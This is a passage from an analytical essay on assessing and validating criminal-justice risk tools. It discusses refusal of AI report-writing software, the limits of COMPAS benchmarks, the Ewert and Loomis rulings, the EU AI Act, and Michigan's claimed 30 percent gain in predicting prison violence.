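The Council recommends involving the community from the outset and tells agencies to take opposition from affected people seriously. But agency leaders approve the tool. Community representatives "raise concerns through advisory processes", so they can influence the decision but have no vote on it.

By Branford and Kraft's standard, participation is superficial if people can't affect what counts as success. The Michigan department's stated goal is to reduce violence. Prisoners would probably share that goal, since many of the victims are prisoners, but they might also want to measure how many people moved to a lower security level or gained access to education. If the department asked them only after choosing the goal and the software, it could not easily act on their answers.

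Microsoft helps fund the task force and employs one of its advisers. These ties do not seem to have made the framework lenient towards vendors, since the Council tells agencies to require independent validation and to reject any company that refuses essential contract terms.

### Can an assessment end in refusal?

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises state leaders for deciding how to use AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate at all. The Council's framework allows refusal, but an agency can still adopt a tool in the "generally avoid" category if it considers alternatives and documents its justification, and the people making that decision may be the ones who wanted the tool.

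Local evaluation can lead a police department to reject a tool. Anchorage's police tried Draft One, software that writes reports from body-camera audio, for three months and decided not to keep it. The manufacturer, Axon, had claimed that Draft One halved the time officers spent writing reports, but the department did not find that it saved time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). *No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a randomised trial of the same product that also found no improvement in writing speed.

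Other parts of the justice system can also refuse AI tools. In late 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police not to use AI to draft reports. According to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025), the prosecutors had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. They had good reason to be strict, because a false statement in a police report could ruin their case.

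Refusing these tools is relatively easy because they failed practical tests. The decision is harder when software is fast and accurate but gives its maker too much influence. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that companies selling report-writing software may also sell the police other technology, which gives them an interest in whether reports mention that technology and how favourably they describe it. This incentive is enough to justify a safeguard, even without evidence that a company has acted on it. An agency could ask for independent checks of how the software describes the company's other products, or buy the software from a company that has no other products.

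Assessments cannot stop the use of tools that nobody reports. In 2025, California state agencies reported using no high-risk automated systems. A year later they reported six, including some they had previously failed to report, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The Council also warns that staff often start using chatbots for case-related work informally, without a purchase that would trigger a review. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* notes that public defenders are often overworked, which may make them especially tempted to do this.

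Public memos would help show whether assessments ever lead agencies to reject a tool, but only if agencies also published memos about the tools they rejected. Otherwise, outsiders would see only approvals and couldn't tell how many proposals had failed.

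## Can technical evaluation stand in for assessment in context?

Contextual assessments are slow, expensive and hard to compare, so agencies have a reason to rely instead on technical evaluation, which tests a tool's predictions against recorded outcomes using a benchmark or a validation study. Some scholars trust such tests more than they trust the officials who might overrule them. Others see a good result as a minimum requirement, and some think that merely having a number can mislead people.

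### What a good result is worth

In *The Accuracy, Equity, and Jurisprudence of Criminal Risk Assessment*, Goel, Shroff, Skeem and Slobogin (2018) respond to complaints that risk assessment instruments are inaccurate, racially biased, opaque and dehumanising. Their case is strongest when the alternative is an official deciding without help. Magistrates in Texas often disagreed about similar cases, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in one city did worse than an algorithm. A contextual assessment also relies on human judgment, often that of a committee that has never met the defendants, whereas an accuracy figure is the same whoever calculates it.

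This is a good argument for testing tools but a weaker one for benchmarks. To compare judges with an algorithm, Angelova and colleagues needed to know which judge heard each case, how defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them, and what the city's law allowed judges to consider. The COMPAS data contain none of this information. Moreover, if human judgment is poor, it follows only that a tool could help, and in Dane County the tool had no measurable effect on outcomes.

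Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* treats technical evaluation as necessary but insufficient. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on its data from its validity, or "fidelity to the real world". The group wants separate validation for each kind of prediction and each setting, since a tool may predict arrests accurately when used before trial but poorly when used after conviction.

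COMPAS includes a scale for predicting misconduct in custody, but *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports that researchers have mostly tested how well COMPAS predicts reoffending after release. A jail that chose the misconduct scale because COMPAS was "validated" would be relying largely on evidence about reoffending.

The group's position is stricter than it sounds. The group knew of no tool whose developers had corrected the training data and checked the correction as it requires. Some of its experts doubted that anyone could collect enough data to do so, and if they are right, no tool can meet the minimum requirement, which would make it effectively a ban on these tools.

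Green and other critics worry that even a correct technical result can mislead people by giving a score more authority. When Louisiana's parole law requires a "validated" instrument, or a judge announces that a score is "statistically validated", prisoners and defendants can't learn from that word how often the score is wrong.

How misleading a score is depends partly on what it replaces. In a three-minute bail hearing, a score may replace little more than a guess. At a Louisiana parole hearing, a score replaced testimony from a warden who knew the prisoner. The argument from human inconsistency is therefore more persuasive for rushed bail hearings, and Green's is more persuasive for parole.

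### The comparison with medicine and education

A defender of court benchmarks could object that if institutional influence were enough to make a benchmark invalid, researchers would also have to stop benchmarking software that detects skin cancer or marks essays. Medical records depend on institutions too, since they cover only people who see a doctor and often use categories designed for billing. Doctors remove and test only the moles that look suspicious, so their data also have selective labels. School grades depend on teachers and funding.

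This objection defeats the simplest version of the argument. But criminal justice differs from medicine in several ways, including coercion. Patients can usually refuse treatment or ask for a second opinion, whereas a defendant can't decline to be jailed. Coercion makes mistakes more serious, so courts should demand better evidence, even though it doesn't make a label less accurate.

The parties in a criminal case also want opposite outcomes, while doctors and patients usually share a goal. A conviction may result from a plea deal in which the prosecutor dropped a serious charge and the defendant gave up a defence. The record then shows what they agreed to, which may differ from what happened. Schools have a milder version of this problem when officials judge them by test scores and teachers respond by coaching pupils for the test.

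The most serious difference for validity is that one party to the dispute often records the outcome. A pathologist can examine a mole without knowing what the software predicted, and a second pathologist can check the same tissue. When the outcome is a new arrest, the police officer's decision creates the label, and nobody can repeat the observation later. In a prison, the officer who reports an assault may also be its victim and the only witness. Even if the officer is honest, a researcher has no independent record to check the report against.

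These differences only partly separate criminal justice from other fields. Doctors sometimes commit psychiatric patients to hospital against their will. Child welfare agencies can remove children from parents who may be fighting them in court, and the agencies themselves record the removals that their software is supposed to predict. Some court software, such as software that transcribes hearings, is easy to check because anyone can replay the recording. The objections therefore apply to any benchmark whose labels come from a party with power over the people in the data, whether or not a court is involved.

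### Rejecting a tool and approving one

If technical evaluation is necessary but insufficient, counties should be able to use a benchmark to reject a tool but not to approve one. Suppose counties are considering 100 tools, of which 20 would improve their decisions. 18 of those 20 pass a benchmark, along with 40 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 58 tools that pass are worth using, or 31 percent, so passing is weak evidence. But only 2 of the 42 that fail would have helped, so counties lose little by rejecting them.

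The advantage shrinks if the labels are poor. If the benchmark passes only 12 of the 20 useful tools, 8 of the 48 it rejects would have helped. This can easily happen with arrest data. In the earlier example of two groups that police caught at different rates, a county that required 90 percent accuracy would have rejected software that predicted reoffending perfectly in favour of software that predicted arrests.

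A poor metric can have the same effect. In the corrected COMPAS data, 36 percent of people had a new arrest, so predicting that nobody would be arrested is right 64 percent of the time. Treating a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest is right about 66 percent of the time. Accuracy therefore makes COMPAS look barely useful, even though it separates defendants by their chance of a new arrest, which the simple rule can't do.

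Rejecting a model is safer when its fault does not depend on disputed labels. If a language model recommends a longer sentence after researchers change only the defendant's sex, that is a fault however accurate the crime records are. A parole office also cannot use a model that needs information from after the date of the forecast, as some entries in the Georgia contest did. Tests on past data are well suited to finding such faults.

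A benchmark can therefore disqualify a tool only when the fault it reveals would matter under any reasonable label. The claim that a good benchmark result can't justify approval is more secure for tools that affect someone's liberty, because past records don't show how judges will respond to a score or whether defendants can challenge it. Such a result comes closer to justifying approval when staff can check the output themselves, as they can with a transcript.

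### Keeping COMPAS for technical comparisons

*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts Bao and colleagues' concerns but still uses the COMPAS data for technical comparison with earlier work. The researchers say they do not aim to contribute to real-world outcomes in criminal justice.

The method they tested, FAIM (Fair Interpolation Method), adjusts scores that another tool has produced. Users give weights to three standards of fairness. The first is calibration, which here means that each group's average score matches its rate of reoffending. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same standard for people who do. Usually no tool can meet all three, so FAIM calculates the adjustment each standard would require and combines the adjustments according to the weights. A court most worried about jailing people needlessly could give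 more weight to the second standard.

The researchers tested FAIM on invented loan applicants, data from the online fashion retailer Zalando, and the COMPAS data. Because they had invented the loan applicants, they knew who was really creditworthy. Without FAIM, the software rejected 99 percent of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. Under one set of weights, FAIM reduced that share to 39 percent. On the COMPAS data, FAIM changed the results very little, because only a few people with scores near the cutoff moved between the low-risk and high-risk groups.

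Comparison with earlier work is a reasonable defence in principle, because readers can't tell whether a new method is better if every paper uses different data. It is less convincing here because the table of COMPAS results compares scores before and after FAIM, rather than FAIM with a rival method, and the invented data show much more clearly what FAIM can do.

The paper also goes beyond technical comparison by recommending abandoning the COMPAS model. It argues that there is no point in turning "random guessing into fair random guessing". This is a claim about a tool that courts use, and the evidence for it is poor. The supporting figures cover only people who scored exactly 5, of whom 47 percent had a new arrest. As the paper explains, even a well-calibrated tool would be right only about half the time near the middle of its scale. The paper also expects predictions for people who scored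 10 to be right at least 90 percent of the time, but COMPAS scores are not probabilities.

A low success rate at a score of 5 is not a good reason to abandon COMPAS, though there may be other good reasons. The paper's recommendation supports Bao and colleagues' concern that researchers doing technical work on court data end up making claims about courts, even when they know the risk and try to avoid it. A paper that compared several algorithms on the COMPAS data and drew no conclusions about courts would be easier to defend, although the objections about privacy and consent would remain.

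### A prisoner's case against untested tools

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores at sentencing but, as Partnership on AI explains, prohibited them from treating a score as decisive. The court noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they had never committed a violent offence.

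In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the federal prison service's use of five tools to assess prisoners' psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on people who were not Indigenous, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

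Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information it uses about a prisoner is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The court first had to decide whether a test score counted as information, and seven of the nine judges held that it did. They reasoned that the service relied on the scores for important decisions, and that people considered the tools useful precisely because scientists could validate them.

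The majority then asked whether the service had taken all reasonable steps, which is a lower standard than all possible steps. The service had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased and could have researched this, but it kept using them without checking. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service told Ewert in 2005 that it would review its assessment tools. A judge and an appeal court relied on this promise when they dismissed an earlier case in 2007, but the service never completed the research.

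The majority therefore declared that the service had broken the law by using the tools without checking their accuracy. Ewert did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. The judges also rejected the idea that prison officials can treat everyone fairly by treating everyone the same. A good average result on a mostly non-Indigenous population would not have been enough.

However, the same lack of research counted against Ewert's constitutional claims. To win on equality, Ewert needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment for that reason, but there was none. All nine judges rejected these claims. Missing evidence hurts whichever side has to prove its case, so a law that makes agencies justify their tools gives prisoners much more protection than one that makes prisoners prove harm.

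Two judges disagreed with the majority about the prison service's legal duty. They thought "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record, and that the service only had to record test scores correctly. In their view, Ewert should have asked a court to review particular decisions that relied on the scores. That would be a narrow remedy for a problem affecting many prisoners, but the majority's declaration was also limited. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), explains that Ewert would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge any decision.

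### Accuracy under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers that apply before any prisoner sues. According to *Beyond Incompatibility*, the Act classifies software that predicts reoffending as high-risk. Developers must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, and their systems must be sufficiently accurate. The Act does not explain how to balance these aims when they conflict, and leaves that mainly to developers.

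When developers choose data to test a system, the Act also requires them to consider where and in what circumstances people will use it. A developer could hardly meet this requirement for software meant for a French court by testing it on data about arrests in Florida.

The Act also bans some predictions, however accurate they are. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. But the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. People will probably disagree about how much an official must add before a prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

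The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original law, most duties on high-risk systems would start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties that cover criminal justice until December 2027 at the latest.

### Michigan's 30 percent

Neither the Canadian nor the European law applies in Michigan, which began testing its new prison classification system on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, the state did not explain its figure of a 30 percent improvement in predicting violence. Cartwright points out that the announcement also doesn't call the system AI. The developer, Recidiviz, does use AI in its wider software.

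The 30 percent is probably not an increase in the share of correct predictions. CBS News reported 355 assaults on Michigan prison employees in 2025 and 527 on prisoners. The state holds about 32,000 people, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, so even if a different prisoner committed each assault, fewer than 3 percent of prisoners committed one. Predicting that nobody would be violent would be right more than 97 percent of the time. A system that is already right more than 77 percent of the time can't improve by 30 percent, because it would then be right more than 100 percent of the time.

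Two other interpretations would have very different effects on prisoners. Suppose 880 prisoners will commit an assault next year, and the old system places 4,000 people in high security, including 300 of the 880. If the new system also places 4,000 people there but includes 390 of the 880, it finds 30 percent more of the violent prisoners, which might reduce assaults.

Alternatively, the new system might find the same 300 people while placing only about 3,080 in high security. Each placement would be 30 percent more likely to be correct. Assaults might not fall, but about 920 people could move to less restrictive levels. Under either interpretation, about 90 percent of the people in high security would not have committed an assault.

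It is unclear which effect Michigan should expect. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* advertises software that finds prisoners who may be ready for a lower security level. But the prison employees' union has complained that the state too often keeps dangerous prisoners in lower-security settings, and the Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC Adding Hundreds of New High-Security Beds to Increase Prison Safety* (2026) announced plans for 870 more high-security beds. Officials could use the same predictions to move prisoners to either lower or higher security levels.

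Records of violence may also depend on where prisoners are housed. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told Daily Press that staff in prisons with mixed security levels may treat everyone as if they were at a higher level. If those staff also report minor fights more readily, prisoners there will look more violent. High security could also prevent assaults or provoke them. Long (2020) studied this kind of problem in Ohio and used data on 32,433 prisoners to compare a risk tool with the state's placement decisions and to examine how security levels affected behaviour.

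Out-of-date information can cause mistakes too. Crampton described a young man whom the state denied parole because it had classified him as a gang member. A new review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years, and he was able to join a programme and leave prison. Michigan's new system can continuously use current data, which might catch such mistakes sooner, but only if someone corrects the underlying record.

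Staff decisions can make validation results harder to interpret. In New Mexico, researchers found that staff overrode the classification tools so often that the validation study could support only limited conclusions. *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* reports that policy required some of these overrides, and that they led to closer supervision than prisoners' scores called for. Recidiviz says its software tracks overrides and lets staff record their reasons, which would help if Michigan uses this feature and publishes the results.

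To judge Michigan's claim and the pilot, a reader would need to know:

- what the 30 percent measures, and whether the comparison is with the old scores or with the levels where staff actually placed people
- whether the test used prisoners and dates that Recidiviz had not used to build the system
- what counts as violence, who records it, and whether reporting differs between prisons
- how well the predictions work for different racial groups, ages and security levels
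- how many people the system would move to higher and lower levels, and how many of those at higher levels would not have been violent
- which facts the system uses, and how a prisoner can correct one that is wrong or out of date
- how often staff override the system, and in which direction
- how assaults and access to programmes change in the pilot prisons compared with similar prisons
- who outside the department and Recidiviz will check the results, and what findings would end the pilot
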